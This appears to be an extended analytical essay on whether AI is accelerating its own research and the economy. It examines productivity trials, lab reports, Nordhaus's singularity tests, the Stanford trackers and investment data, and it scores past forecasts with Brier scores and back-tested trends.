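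Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. This is an important reason not to treat Moore's law as a measure of intelligence, but the chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also asked for a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, published later, provide one for software tasks, although companies also increased computing exponentially to achieve that growth.

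The loop may not depend on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps to design better chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Either effect can make up for a low r in a single sector. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

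The result counters the view that diminishing returns in software would settle the matter. It is not a forecast, because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated. The routes that need new chip factories are also slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for the loop through chip technology and 80 per cent for the one through chip production. These numbers are judgements, not measurements, and the lowest is for the software loop, which would run fastest.

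### Trials and surveys

All these models describe what would happen after AI takes over the research. A watcher can also ask how much AI speeds up research today. The best way to find out is to choose at random who uses it.

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. They had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that the programmers knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

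That result is a poor guide to AI in late 2026, because the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour and the programmers already knew their own projects very well. It is still useful as a check on what people say about their productivity. These programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, overestimating its benefit by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025. Returning programmers now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both margins of error included no change. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. This selection effect probably hid part of the benefit. A fair comparison group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

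Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on self-assessment. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated the gain at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and that Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4-fold. If people still overestimated by a factor of 1.5, the corrected gains would be 0.9-fold to 1.3-fold for the first group and about 2.7-fold for the second. The true correction could easily be larger or smaller now.

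Even if the figure of 4 is accurate, AI research may have sped up by much less than that. If people's work is a third of research effort and computing power stays the same, making people four times as productive raises total effort by about 60 per cent. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. That boost then fades as improvements get harder to find, unless the next models raise productivity enough to make up for it.

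Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, each point added only 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken a ninefold rise.

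This is the most useful calculation in the field, because a company could repeat it with every new model. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the strength of the loop now depends on the latest figure. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought the entire fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain acceleration. However, Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration but that the feedback is getting stronger, and their evidence supports the second claim better than the first.

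### Reports from inside the laboratories

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report found no significant acceleration of its research. That seems to conflict with an interview published on 29 November in which, The News International reported, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in its recent gains. The laboratory had a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, since a finding of rapid acceleration would invite demands for tighter controls, and Kavukcuoglu had a reason to emphasize AI's contribution because executives have products to promote.

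AI could supply a large share of DeepMind's research effort while the capability index rose no faster than before, because each improvement was harder to find than the last, as happened with computer chips. To tell whether this was happening or AI was making no difference, DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, perhaps by having a few teams work without it for several months.

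The AI Futures Project drew a much bolder conclusion from METR's finding that capabilities at another laboratory, Anthropic, were advancing about twice as fast as before. It estimated that AI was already speeding up the company's research, and this estimate was the main evidence for its shorter forecasts in November 2026. If AI caused the whole doubling in pace, and λ is 0.6, total research effort must have risen about threefold beyond what was needed to keep the old pace. A fourfold gain in staff productivity would supply only about half of that. The rest could have come from a faster increase in staff and chips, or λ could be higher than 0.6. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how much its research staff and computing power grew in each period.

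### The share of code that AI writes

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It is easy to measure and shows that researchers have changed how they work, but is a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 30 days of writing code, and AI instantly does 80 per cent of the coding. The project now takes 76 days, so it is 1.3 times as fast. If people spend 10 days checking the AI's code, the project takes 86 days and the speed-up is less than 1.2. If the AI takes as long as the people it replaces, it can write 80 per cent of the code without shortening the project at all.

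The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. The share of code written by AI is at best a rough guide to the share of tasks it performs. It can also rise because AI writes longer programs than a person would, or writes code that nobody would otherwise have thought worth writing. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the productivity gain that its staff reported.

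According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. This is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, but it still measures tasks rather than discoveries.

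A better series would measure what the research produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months. If AI is speeding up the search for better software, that halving time should get shorter, even in a laboratory that has stopped adding staff and chips.

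## Looking for signs in current economic data

AI could greatly speed up AI research before the rest of the economy changed much, so a watcher also needs tests that use economic statistics. The best-known set comes from *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015). He wanted to keep "a running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating, and wrote that the paper was "not a tract for or against Singularity". He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year.

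### Why cheap computing may not be enough

Computing has become enormously cheaper since 1940 without making the whole economy grow much faster. Nordhaus argues that this is because computing can't replace goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and these other inputs.

Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, companies use about 14 per cent more computing per worker, so they spend nearly 3 per cent more on computing relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 5 per cent more and spend 5 per cent less. If this continues for decades, computing comes to account for most of the economy in the first case, while in the second its share becomes so small that further improvements hardly matter.

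When the elasticity is above 1, growth eventually explodes because companies can invest the output of computers in more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200 per cent a year in year 80, although workers' share of total income fell towards zero.

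In this simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, passes 80 per cent. A standard formula shows how long that might take:

> capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and effective capital counts one machine as two if it is twice as good. For the capital share to rise from 40 to 80 per cent, the ratio on the left must rise sixfold. The table shows how long this takes if machines improve but their number stays the same.

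| Elasticity | Necessary rise in effective capital per worker | Years at 10% improvement a year | Years at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 94 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 56 | 13 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 38 | 9 |

Investment in more machines would shorten all these times. Nordhaus's 70 years is therefore one result among many, and it depends on two numbers that AI could change.

The evidence on the elasticity is unfavourable to a singularity. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and weak methods. However, nearly all of this evidence is about machines that still needed people to run them. Nordhaus (2017), in a revised version of his paper, gave the example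 of an aircraft crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. He saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, so past estimates are a poor guide to what happens once AI can do a whole job.

### The scoreboard in 2015

Nordhaus turned the model into seven tests and applied them to US data.

| What a singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
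|---|---|---|
| Goods whose prices fall fastest take a growing share of spending | Their share shrank slightly, which cut growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| The capital share rises | It rose by nearly half a point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
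| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Yearly growth fell from 2.0% in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Five tests were negative and two positive. Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends to see how far away a singularity might be. The capital share was about 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 points a year, so it had 40 points to go:

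> 40 ÷ 0.47 = 85 years

That puts the date at about 2100, counting from his last data, and he allowed 20 years either way. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

Nordhaus called this kind of projection primitive, and it is even less certain than his margin suggests. The capital share had risen by only 0.19 points a year since 1990, and at that pace it would need about 210 years. The meaning of the rise is also unclear. If the elasticity is below 1, better and more plentiful machines should reduce the capital share, so something else must have pushed it up. He mentioned housing and measurement errors as possible causes. The positive result is therefore only weak evidence that machines are replacing people.

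The model also leaves out the feedback loop in AI research. Growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, as Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*. The negative tests are therefore evidence against a gradual takeover by ordinary computing, but they are little evidence about what would happen if AI started to improve itself.

In 2017 Nordhaus removed the tests on wages and the price of capital goods. He also stopped counting the spending test, because a shift in what people buy can raise growth but cannot make it explode. In their place he added the elasticity and a test for hidden productivity. He found the data on the elasticity ambiguous. If better computing were raising productivity in ways the statistics missed, industries that use computers should show unusually fast gains, and most didn't. Four of the six tests were now negative or ambiguous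 and two were weakly positive. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has the same six indicators, calls the conclusion that a singularity is not near "tentative", and presents the tests as a source of early warning signs.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) is a scoreboard of this kind, updated monthly. It follows twelve US indicators, including three of Nordhaus's six: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital.

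For each series, the lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how the series might have continued if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It then checks where the latest one-year average falls among the simulations. The indicator counts as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation if that average is at or above the 95th percentile, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and the 95th, contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise. These rules are better than judging a chart by eye because anyone can apply them to next month's data.

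On 1 July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation":

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy use |

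If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve series were independent, six or more would reach mild or strong by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but three of them measure overlapping kinds of software and equipment. The flat baseline also makes old trends look new. A share that had risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, which could easily count as strong evidence although its pace never changed. The lab chose this baseline because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, which is reasonable for judging where the economy is heading. To judge whether change is accelerating, though, one would compare each series with a continuation of its old trend, and the lab itself describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

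The lab dropped another of Nordhaus's tests, the ratio of capital to output, because it was unsure whether a singularity would raise or lower the ratio. Companies might build a lot of AI equipment before it produced much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more, which would lower it. Nordhaus had counted a slowly falling ratio as evidence against a singularity, but it could also be a sign of a singularity's late stage.

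The tracker's most original part is its supply-chain measures, which trace a dollar spent on a product back through every supplier and add up how much of it goes to owners of capital. If the figure for electronics reached 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. This could happen in one industry long before it showed in national totals. In July the figure for electronics was flat or falling slightly.

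### Is productivity taking off?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has argued that AI's effect on productivity is starting to show. He had earlier explained, with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, why the effect might be delayed. Companies that adopt a new technology first spend years retraining staff and reorganising work. Statisticians mostly don't count this effort as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first, then rises quickly once the effort pays off.

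*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a different explanation. Output per hour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 per cent after 2022. Output grew at much the same pace in both periods, but growth in hours worked slowed sharply. For example, if output grows by 2.5 per cent a year and growth in hours drops from 1.2 to 0.1 per cent, productivity growth rises from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent even though the economy is growing no faster.

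Automation could also produce this pattern, so CSIS compared industries. Those that cut hours most after 2022 had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent.

This is a good case against crediting AI with the gains of 2022 to 2024. It is much weaker for 2026, because the detailed industry productivity figures stop in 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own. CSIS also cites slower growth in measured capital, which would be odd during a technology boom, but concedes that unrecorded investment could explain it, as Brynjolfsson thinks it does. Surveys of how much time companies spend on retraining and reorganisation would help settle this.

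The latest US figures do not settle whether growth is accelerating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before. That is faster than before the pandemic but at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth is not currently accelerating. Axios reported that the economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, which looks more like the late 1990s. But this was a single quarter, and part of the growth came from building data centres, which adds to output at the time of construction even if the centres never earn a profit.

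Workers' share of income has reached a record low. The International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The remaining 50.4 per cent is not comparable with Nordhaus's 40 per cent capital share, because it includes taxes on production, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and the earnings of self-employed people, and his series divides income differently. The fall in workers' share is in the direction expected in a singularity, but the share was already falling well before today's AI existed.

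Employment data may give an earlier signal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 companies to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0 per cent a year. Across all ages the gap is much smaller, with annual growth of 1.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same pattern among young workers but no link to whether their employers encouraged the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

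### What investors expect

Unlike output statistics, which describe the past, investment reflects expectations about the future. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investment data to work out how much growth companies expect. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 per cent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

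They assume that the companies expect at least to break even. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity, so they calculate that productivity would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending planned up to 2027. They then suppose an even chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. By 2030 this adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth, depending on how many jumps occur. Even the highest figure, spread over four years, is about 12 per cent a year, which is below Nordhaus's 20 per cent.

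The method shows what the spending implies if the companies are right, but they may be wrong. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily before their boom collapsed. A company might even build data centres that it expects to lose money on average, if it thinks falling behind its rivals would be worse. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) questions whether customers will spend enough. For decades, people have bought more computing as it got cheaper, but only enough to keep information technology at a roughly constant share of the economy. If that continues, most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. Quiggin found this outcome slightly more plausible in November 2026, though he thought nobody could be sure. The spending is good evidence that the companies take very fast growth seriously, but what customers pay for AI over the next few years will be better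 evidence of whether that growth is coming.

Interest rates reflect the expectations of a much wider group. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the economy soon. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years or expect AI to kill everybody, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. A low long-term real rate would then be evidence that investors expect neither outcome.

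Uncertainty about growth weakens this signal. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If everybody is sure that incomes will double, savers will want two dollars back for each one they lend, an interest rate of 100 per cent. If incomes are instead equally likely to stay the same or triple, the average is still a doubling, but an extra dollar is worth more if the boom doesn't arrive, so people save for that case and the rate is only 50 per cent. The effect is larger in Wachter and Wachter's model, where expected long-term growth is about 7 per cent a year but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

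Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* counted the ten-year real interest rate as neutral in an earlier reading, but by July counted it as mild evidence of a takeoff. Factors other than AI, such as government borrowing, could have raised the rate. Borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates even if AI disappoints. Economists also disagree about whether accelerating growth would raise or lower rates. Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, though this is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital becomes ever more productive. A modest rise in rates, or a modest level, is therefore only weak evidence for or against a singularity.

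### Can the data warn in time?

The main objection to all these tests is that they detect a change only once it is under way. The Stanford lab partly accepts this. It chose to track direct economic effects instead of more speculative early signs, and Brynjolfsson himself warns against relying on "lagging indicators of AI’s effects". Some of the delay is statistical, because the tracker averages a year of data and yearly ups and downs can hide a gradual change, as they can in world output. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and ordinary variation takes growth above 3.1 per cent only one year in twenty. If AI raises that normal rate by another 0.3 points each year, the indicator will typically not reach the strong category until the sixth year. A jump to 10 per cent growth would put it there within a year.

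Companies are also slow to change how they work. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to have no visible effect on productivity figures until companies stop using it to cut costs and start using it to build new things. This may be true, but people could also use it to explain away any disappointing figure for years. One could test it by checking whether companies that have already made the switch are growing faster than similar companies that haven't.

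*Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports a stronger version of the objection, the economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics. Free services are the usual example. Nordhaus estimated in 2015 that the unmeasured value of personal internet use was about $135 billion a year, which would add 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth. His stated assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 percentage points. Even the larger figure is tiny compared with growth of 20 per cent a year. In addition, two of his tests, the capital share and the share of information capital, compare sums of money, so errors in adjusting prices for quality hardly affect them.

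Nordhaus was confident that the signs would come early enough for people to prepare. In his simulation they do, because the capital share rises for decades before growth takes off. But with an elasticity of 2 and machines that improve by 50 per cent a year, the capital share rises from 40 to 80 per cent in less than nine years, and official figures arrive months late. Growth might also take off well before the capital share reaches 80 per cent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. In that scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so the capital share would be only 55 per cent.

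A negative reading can still rule out claims about what should already have happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* calculates that if Kurzweil's account of accelerating returns were right, the US economy should have grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, growth exceeded that rate in only two years, 2004 and 2021, and the second was a recovery from the pandemic. Similarly, the July reading rules out the claim that explosive growth had already spread through the US economy by then, but not rapid progress inside a few laboratories or a take-off that starts next year.

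Later data on labour's share will rule out more. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed by 2030. If labour's share fell evenly from 2026 to the scenario's 2030 level, it would be about 52.5 per cent in 2028. If it is still close to 60 per cent at the end of 2029, it would have to drop by 15 points in a single year to match the scenario, about thirty times the pace that Nordhaus measured.

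## Recording forecasts and scoring them

Data can count against a claim only if someone wrote it down before the data arrived. Otherwise, people tend to remember a vague prediction as matching whatever happened.

### What to write down

A forecast that others can judge has exact wording, a probability, a deadline and a named judge, and nobody edits it afterwards. "AI will soon solve a famous maths problem" has none of these. A usable version would be:

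> There is a 20 per cent probability that an AI system will have settled one of the Millennium Prize problems by 31 December 2026. This forecast was recorded on 1 January 2025. The test is whether a proof-checking program accepts the proof.

AI settled one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, so this forecast came true. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years, so the forecast would still be undecided if the prize committee were the judge. The forecast also doesn't say whether the AI may work with a mathematician's guidance, so people could dispute whether a proof that the two found together counts.

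Leaving out a forecast's probability causes the most trouble. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear how likely the company thinks this is. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50 per cent, while other statements are weaker. Judging the prediction could also be slow if the company does not release its most powerful systems. The article also records the opposing forecast that Anthropic's prediction will be clearly false by the middle of 2027.

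### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts in 1950:

> Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Here are two imaginary forecasters who answered three questions in January 2025:

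| Question | Outcome | Enthusiast | Doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI settle a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026? | Yes | 90%, scores 0.01 | 20%, scores 0.64 |
| Will the best score on SWE-bench Verified reach 85% by the end of 2025? | No | 90%, scores 0.81 | 30%, scores 0.09 |
| Will OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reach $18 billion by the end of 2025? | Yes | 80%, scores 0.04 | 70%, scores 0.09 |
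| **Brier score** | | **0.29** | **0.27** |

The doubter wins narrowly, and both do worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports a best SWE-bench score of 81 per cent. If that score had been four points higher, the enthusiast would have scored 0.02 and the doubter 0.41. Because one test result can reverse this comparison, it is worth very little. A serious comparison needs dozens of questions, preferably on unrelated subjects.

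The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect the lowest, and so best, score by saying so: 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50 per cent.

### Dickerson's formula

Smart's example of a successful forecast, Richard Dickerson's formula for the number of solved protein structures, looks nearly perfect in Chou's notes, where it misses the total for March 2001 by only 57. Protein Data Bank's *PDB Newsletter Number 13* (2002) confirms the gap and gives the formula, which Dickerson wrote in a letter in 1978:

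> new structures per year = e^(0.19 × years since 1960)

The formula gives about 1 new structure for 1961 and 25 for 1977, so the rise from 1 to 23 in Chou's notes was probably in the number of new structures per year, although Chou presents it as a total.

The yearly figures can be added up and compared with the archive's count of structures found by X-ray crystallography, in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. The newsletter gives the formula's totals for 2001 and 2004.

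| End of year | Formula | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,700 | 493 |
| 1995 | 4,500 | 3,275 |
| 2001 | 13,941 | 13,792 |
| 2004 | 24,667 | 24,299 |
| 2010 | 77,000 | 60,391 |
| 2025 | 1,330,000 | 200,521 |

The formula and the archive's count agree closely for only a few years. In 1990 the formula was more than three times too high. *The data universe of structural biology* describes early deposits as entirely voluntary, so the archive missed some solved structures, which accounts for part of that gap. The archive then tripled between 1992 and 1994 and caught up with the formula. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* describes its later growth as "more or less linear" and notes that researchers had already solved many of the easier structures. Since 2016 the archive has added roughly 10,000 of these structures a year, and the formula is now more than six times too high.

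A forecast within 2 per cent after more than twenty years is still impressive. But somebody noticed the match in 2001 and publicised it, whereas a check in 1990 or 2025 would have shown a poor match. Anyone can discover this because Dickerson's formula is specific. Smart's claim in the same talk that computation never slows down has no number or date, so no check could show it to be wrong by a factor of six. Smart sensibly advised his audience to test whether a prediction holds for two or three years and then for five to ten. Fixing those dates in advance prevents anyone from choosing the date when the forecast looks best.

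### Back-testing a trend

One success or failure can't show how far to trust trends in general, so Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested many trends. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the forecast costs with the actual ones. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to twenty years ahead.

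In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year lowers the cost for every later year. The forecaster also has to estimate the steady amount from limited data, and an error in it grows with every year of the forecast. Together these give

> typical error = K × √[(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)]

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes in the record and τ (tau) is how many years ahead the forecast looks. Farmer and Lafond report that errors in the real data grew much as a version of this formula predicts.

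Transistor prices fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a K of 0.24, over a record of 37 yearly changes. For these figures the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | Typical error | The same error as a delay or advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 | 6 months |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 1.8 | 14 months |
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 2.4 | 21 months |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 3.9 | 33 months |

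Extending a long, steady trend can predict timing fairly well. When a price forecast is off by a factor of four after twenty years, the predicted price still arrives less than three years early or late. But when the trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, the typical error after twenty years is a factor of 30, and many of the data series in the AI debate are about that short.

The results may make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their full records did not show a clear improvement. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Good years also tend to follow good years, which makes long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula implies, so Farmer and Lafond widened their error margins. Expert opinion is not obviously more reliable, however. For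 several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Kurzweil and the early forecasters

Ray Kurzweil deserves credit for publishing many dated predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a total of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI forecasts, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged roughly half to be right. A later group of volunteers found more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false.

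Kurzweil gave no probabilities. If he was certain of every prediction, his Brier score is the share that failed, which is 0.14 by his own grading and about 0.5 by the volunteers'. Loose wording explains part of the difference. He predicted that telephones that translate speech would be "commonly used" by 2009. The technology existed by then but few people used it, so a generous judge could reasonably count the prediction as right and a strict one could count it as wrong. The volunteers' grades are better evidence because the volunteers had no reputation at stake. Getting half right is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but it is far from the near-certainty with which Kurzweil presents his later dates.

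Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had also examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Critics often cite this as proof that the date always recedes, which can happen even when forecasters are honest. If AI has the same small chance of arriving every year, adding up to an even chance over twenty years, then the right forecast is always "an even chance within twenty years" until it arrives. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after sixty years is one in eight. If the forecast is instead "ten years away", as in Shermer's joke, that chance is only one in 64. Forecasters who kept saying ten years for six decades were therefore almost certainly overconfident, while those who said twenty may have been unlucky, provided that they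 meant an even chance and not a firm date.

### Recent surveys and panels

Expert forecasts since 2024 have mostly been wrong in the other direction. Todd scored his own forecasts alongside those of LEAP, a panel of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%; most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
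| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%; the averages for each group were lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

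Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Early success does not strictly refute a median forecast. But if the researchers thought success was equally likely each year, they gave it only about a 4 per cent chance by September 2026, which scores 0.92. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

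These misses are not independent, because one unexpected advance in reasoning could explain the results in both mathematics and programming. The experts underestimated AI on many specific tasks, but the record doesn't show that they underestimated everything. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year to be 88 per cent, which was seven points too high, although they underestimated the companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters on Todd's questions correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

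A wrong forecast of a test score also doesn't always give the forecaster a reason to change their date for human-level AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But someone could expect very high scores and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider the tests a poor guide to it. A surprising score should change that person's date much less.

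### Scoring the dismissers

Claims that something will not happen soon are forecasts too. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson wrote that if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". He added that there was obvious potential for surprises, and he gave no probability. Shermer wrote in 2012 that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. Neither man will live long enough to see his forecast confirmed, though it could be proved wrong at any time.

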